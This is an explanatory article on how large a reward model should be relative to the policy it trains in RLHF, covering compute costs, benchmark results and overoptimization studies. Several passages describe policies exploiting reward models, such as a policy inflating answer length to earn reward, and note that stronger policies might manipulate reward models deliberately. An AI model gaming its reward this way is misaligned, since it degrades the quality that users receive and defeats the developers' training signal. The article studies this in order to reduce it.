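R2M was designed to help the reward model keep up as the policy changes, and its results fit that aim better than the idea that it mainly closes a gap between model families. It added 6.1 points for the Llama policy, which came from the same family as the reward model, but only 2.9 for the Qwen policy. If R2M worked mainly by closing that gap, it should have helped Qwen more, although the Llama policy was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. R2M adds little compute, but its new layer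 is fitted to one policy, so a developer would probably have to retrain it for another.

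## Why are reward models usually at least as large as the policy, and when can they be smaller?

In most published recipes, the reward model has at least as many parameters as the policy. A larger reward model is harder for the policy to exploit, and scoring an answer takes less compute than generating it and training the policy on it, unless the reward model is several times the policy's size. But experiments show gradual gains from size, with no jump when the reward model matches the policy. A reward model smaller than the policy can do well if it is trained well enough or only has to judge a narrow range of answers.

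### Which sizes have developers paired?

The table lists some of the better-documented pairings.

| Developer and policy | Year | Reward model | Policy size | Reward model's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 6 billion | Up to 175 billion | As little as 1/29 |
| Anthropic, assistant | 2022 | 52 billion | 13 million to 52 billion | Equal or larger |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 340B Instruct | 2024 | 340 billion | 340 billion | Equal |
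| Alibaba, QwQ-32B (WorldPM test) | 2025 | 72 billion | 32 billion | 2.3 times |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Cascade models | 2025 | 72 billion | 8 and 14 billion | 9 and 5 times |

InstructGPT is the clear exception, because Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on new comparisons, but its training was less stable, and it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller model led to equally strong policies, though the team gave no figures.

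NVIDIA has since used reward models far larger than the policy. Its reward models for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 both started from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

A reward model is often the same size as the policy because both start from the same model. DeepSeek, for example, trained its reward model from DeepSeek-V3's SFT checkpoints. Many developers don't publish the size of their reward model, so the claim that reward models are usually at least as large as the policy rests on a small sample.

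### What does a larger reward model cost?

A common estimate is that a model performs 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. The table applies this estimate to an 8-billion-parameter policy that writes a 1,000-token answer. The drift penalty requires the reference pass, which computes the answer's probability under the starting policy.

| Step | Operations | Share of the total before scoring |
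|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20% |
| Reference pass | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20% |
| Updating the policy | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 60% |
| Total before scoring | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 100% |
| Scoring with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Adds 20% |
| Scoring with 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Adds 175% |

In general, a reward model with $R$ parameters adds a fraction

$$\frac{2R}{10P} = \frac{R}{5P}$$

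to the cost of training a policy with $P$ parameters. Scoring is cheap when the two are the same size, but a reward model five times larger than the policy doubles the bill.

Besides scoring, OpenAI was concerned about the compute needed for PPO's value function, which started from the reward model and so had the same size. Running the value function on each answer and training it takes 8 operations per parameter per token. The reward model takes another 2, for a total of 10, as many as the policy itself needs. A reward model and value function with 6 billion parameters each add about 3% to the compute needed to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, while 175-billion-parameter versions double it. GRPO has no value function, so the reward model adds only the compute for scoring.

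A large reward model adds proportionally less compute when the policy is a reasoning model. The policies in *Nemotron-Cascade* can reason before they answer, and NVIDIA gives the reward model only the final answer. If an 8-billion-parameter policy writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token answer, it uses ten times as much compute as in the table, but the reward model still processes only 1,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter reward model therefore adds 17.5% to the policy's compute instead of 175%.

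A mixture-of-experts model also takes less compute than a dense model of the same size, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses about 22 billion, so scoring a 1,000-token answer with it would add about 55% to the total in the table.

Scoring takes a smaller share of the total time than of the total operations, because a policy writes its answer one token at a time while a scalar reward model reads the whole answer at once. However, a larger reward model needs more memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for one with 8 billion. A mixture-of-experts model also has to keep all its parameters available.

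Generative judges use more compute than scalar reward models. Suppose a judge reads two 1,000-token answers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then repeats this with the answers swapped to cancel out any bias toward the first answer. It processes 6,000 tokens for two answers, three times as many as a scalar reward model would.

### Is a small reward model easier to exploit?

The most detailed measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring exploitation with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so the team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place and called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90,000 of them to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model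 and tracked how the gold score changed.

As training went on, the gold score rose and later fell, even though the score from the policy's own reward model kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constant $a$ sets the initial gain, and $b$ sets how quickly exploitation eats into it. The team could use the same $a$ for every reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

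Setting the slope of this curve to zero shows how much a smaller $b$ is worth:

$$d^{*} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad G(d^{*}) = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. If $b$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5. Reducing $b$ by one-fifth therefore lets the policy move much further before the gold score starts to fall, and raises the peak by about a third.

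The trend was smooth across the range of reward model sizes, with no apparent break at 1.2 billion parameters, the size of the policy. The results support using a larger reward model, but they give no reason to treat the policy's size as a minimum.

The gold model substitutes for human judges, but it comes from the same GPT-3 series as the other models. Gao and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to human judgments, partly because reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model shares an error with a smaller reward model, its scores won't reveal when a policy exploits that error.

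Anthropic tested relative size in the same year by training seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in one set of runs with a 52-billion-parameter reward model and in another with a reward model of the policy's own size. The small policies with equally small reward models eventually scored poorly on a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model. That evaluation may have favored the policies trained with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, since the two 52-billion-parameter models had the same pretraining and differed only in which half of the human comparisons they were trained on.

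The runs also showed that training was harder to keep stable when the policy was much smaller than the reward model. Almost all the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter assistants, so the answers of much smaller policies were probably unfamiliar to the reward model. Even so, policies more than fifty times smaller than the reward model improved.

*Nemotron-Cascade* gives a recent example of a policy exploiting a small reward model. NVIDIA built reward models from Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and their RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2. A reward model initialized from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM did better early in training but finished at 94.1. NVIDIA then used reward models across this size range to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer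 answers, and its Arena Hard score was much lower when the test corrected for style. With the largest reward model, answer lengths stayed much steadier.

The smallest reward model was the same size as the policy, so equal size didn't prevent exploitation. With a drift penalty already in place, NVIDIA partly compensated by changing how it averaged the loss over tokens and by compressing extreme rewards. These changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the Arena Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model was stable without such measures, so one benefit of a larger reward model is less tuning.

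### How much better does the policy become?

A larger reward model improves the finished policy only fairly slightly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and ran a similar comparison with a Llama 3 8B policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu, with reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks for the first two policies and five for GLM4, so they can be compared only within a study.

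| Policy | Before PPO | With an equally large reward model | With a larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | 56.8 | 62.2 (13B) | 62.8 (70B) |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3 | 64.9 (8B) | 65.8 (70B) |
| GLM4-9B, 4 answers per prompt | 50.7 | 52.3 (9B) | 53.5 (32B) |
| GLM4-9B, 16 answers per prompt | 50.7 | 53.0 (9B) | 53.6 (32B) |

The reward model the same size as the policy already provided between 57% and 90% of the gain. For Tülu, moving to a 70-billion-parameter reward model added 0.6 points and, by the estimate above, raised training compute by about 70%, even without counting the value function. Ivison and colleagues recommend the larger model but note that the 13-billion-parameter one does almost as well and is an option when compute is limited.

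The larger reward model helped most in mathematics, where it raised Tülu's score on grade-school problems to 58%, compared with 53% for the smaller one. When the team took its training prompts from the math benchmark's training set, a 70-billion-parameter reward model brought the policy from 46% to 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with these prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. A large reward model therefore seems most useful when the policy trains on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on.

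A large reward model does not guarantee a better policy, however. When the team added math and coding prompts to the Llama 3 policy's training and kept the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the average fell to 58.9, below the policy's starting average.

Hou and colleagues also found that the larger reward model helped on reasoning tests, but the smaller, 9-billion-parameter one produced the better policy on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general chat. They suggest the larger model may have fitted noise in the human preferences. In WorldPM, larger models similarly improved more on checkable questions than on matters of taste.

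The GLM4 results also allow a comparison between using a larger reward model and sampling more answers. By the same estimate, 4 answers scored by the 32-billion-parameter reward model take a little over a third as much compute as 16 answers scored by the 9-billion-parameter one. The policy did at least as well with the larger reward model and fewer answers, scoring 53.5 compared with 53.0. A developer who already samples several answers per prompt may therefore gain more from a larger reward model than from further samples.

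The creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues suggest larger gains from larger judges. They rated trained Qwen3 policies on an Elo scale, averaging each policy's best five checkpoints. With judges that give only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 1467 when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. With judges that reason first, training with the 8-billion-parameter judge gave a higher score than training with the 14-billion one, 1488 to 1437.

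Across all runs with verdict-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a rise of about 136 points in the stories' ratings, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 69% of comparisons. But the 32-billion-parameter model that rated the stories had also labeled the judges' training data, so part of the rise may come from larger judges imitating that model more closely rather than judging fiction better.

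Doubling the policy's size went with a larger rise in rating, about 176 points. The highest-rated policy, at 1645, had 8 billion parameters, while its judge had only 4 billion. If a developer can enlarge only one of the two models, these results favor enlarging the policy, although a larger policy also takes more compute each time someone uses it.

### Does a stronger policy need a larger reward model?

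A reward model has to recognize the differences in quality that its policy can produce. If a strong policy writes some correct proofs and others with a subtle gap, and the reward model scores them alike, the policy can't learn to avoid the gap. As the policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, so the reward model should need to improve too. Using a larger reward model is one way to do this, and it also reduces the risk of a mismatch between the knowledge of the two models.

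Hou and colleagues' results seem to support this argument. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. However, the gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so relative size can't be the only cause. Larger policies start with higher scores and have fewer mistakes left to fix.

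Gao and colleagues tested the argument more directly by training policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model they shared. The larger policy gained less, as expected. But its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of movement from the starting policy, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, which measures exploitation, was nearly the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

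Two policy sizes are too few to establish a rule, and Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. Policies with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best after about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The larger policies may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450, so the outcome depended on the judge's training as well as its size.

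Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so their trends might not hold for policies that can.

A reward model can be considerably smaller than its policy and still be useful. In POLAR's PPO runs, four conventional reward models were smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, and three of them improved it.

### Can better training make up for size?

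Malik and colleagues initialized reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and trained them on the same 350,000 comparisons. The table compares these reward models on RewardBench 2 with two of Skywork's second-generation models, which started from smaller Llama Instruct models and were trained on far more data.

| Reward model | Factuality | Math | Ties | Instructions | Safety | Focus | Average |
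|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, 8B | 74.3 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 |
| Malik and colleagues, 70B | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Skywork, 3B | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 45.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 74.7 |
| Skywork, 8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |

Trained on the same data, the larger model scored 3.3 points higher on average. It was better at Factuality, Math and Ties, and slightly worse in the other three categories. Without Ties, its lead shrinks to 1.5 points. The gain in Factuality is the least surprising, since a larger language model should know more facts.

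Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one on everything except Ties. It also beat the best 70-billion-parameter scalar model from another developer, which averaged 76.5. By the estimate above, it uses about a ninth of the compute per answer. Size still mattered within Skywork's series, where the 8-billion-parameter model led the 3-billion-parameter one by 9.4 points.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that the same trade-off applies to exploitation. Reward models with the same loss on new comparisons withstood best-of-N optimization about equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, models of every size did little better than guessing.

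A benchmark score alone can't show that a small reward model can replace a larger one. Ivison and colleagues compared a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of data sets with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback. The smaller model scored higher on RewardBench (79.8 vs. 73.6), but the larger one was better at choosing among 16 answers (61.1 vs. 58.3), and the policy trained with it had a higher average score (62.8 vs. 61.6).

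### How small can a reward model be?

People can often tell that a story is dull without being able to write a better one. If judging is also easier than writing for language models, a reward model should need less capacity than its policy. InstructGPT fits this view, as does the 8-billion-parameter story writer with its smaller judge. But the experiments with larger judges don't settle which task is harder, and a model can fail to judge a task it could do itself, as in Zhou's math experiment.

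In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tried reward models with only 150 million and 400 million parameters. These models started from ModernBERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Pan gave each model two answers and a sentence stating which is better, with the choice left blank, and trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
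|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One general model, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| A 70B model based on Llama 3 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On RewardBench's reasoning items, the 400-million-parameter specialist matched a model 175 times its size. The comparison favors the specialist because it was given both answers together, while the standard test has the reward model score each answer separately. The small models also depended heavily on specialization, as a single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three subjects did worse than the three 150-million-parameter specialists.

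Chat was the weakest subject, perhaps partly because of the starting checkpoint. Most large reward models start from language models already trained on conversations, but ModernBERT had not been. After Pan fine-tuned it for one pass over example conversations, the chat score rose from 78.8 to 83.9.

Providing a reference answer also makes the task easier for a small reward model. With references, POLAR's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model trained an 8-billion-parameter policy almost as well as the 7-billion-parameter version did.

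Small reward models save the most compute when a developer uses them to choose answers for users instead of to train a policy. Training ends, but best-of-N sampling requires scoring answers for every request, and there is no policy update to make scoring a smaller share of the total compute. If an 8-billion-parameter policy writes 16 answers of 1,000 tokens each, scoring them with a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much compute as writing them. One of Pan's 400-million-parameter specialists could pick a winner by knockout in 15 comparisons, using about 9% as much compute as writing the answers.

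The knockout format suits this use better than it suits reinforcement learning, because the specialist outputs a choice between two answers, while PPO and GRPO need a score for each one. A developer could train the policy on the choices with online DPO, as Raychev and colleagues did with their judges. Pan didn't train a policy with the small models, so we don't yet know how soon a policy would learn to exploit them.
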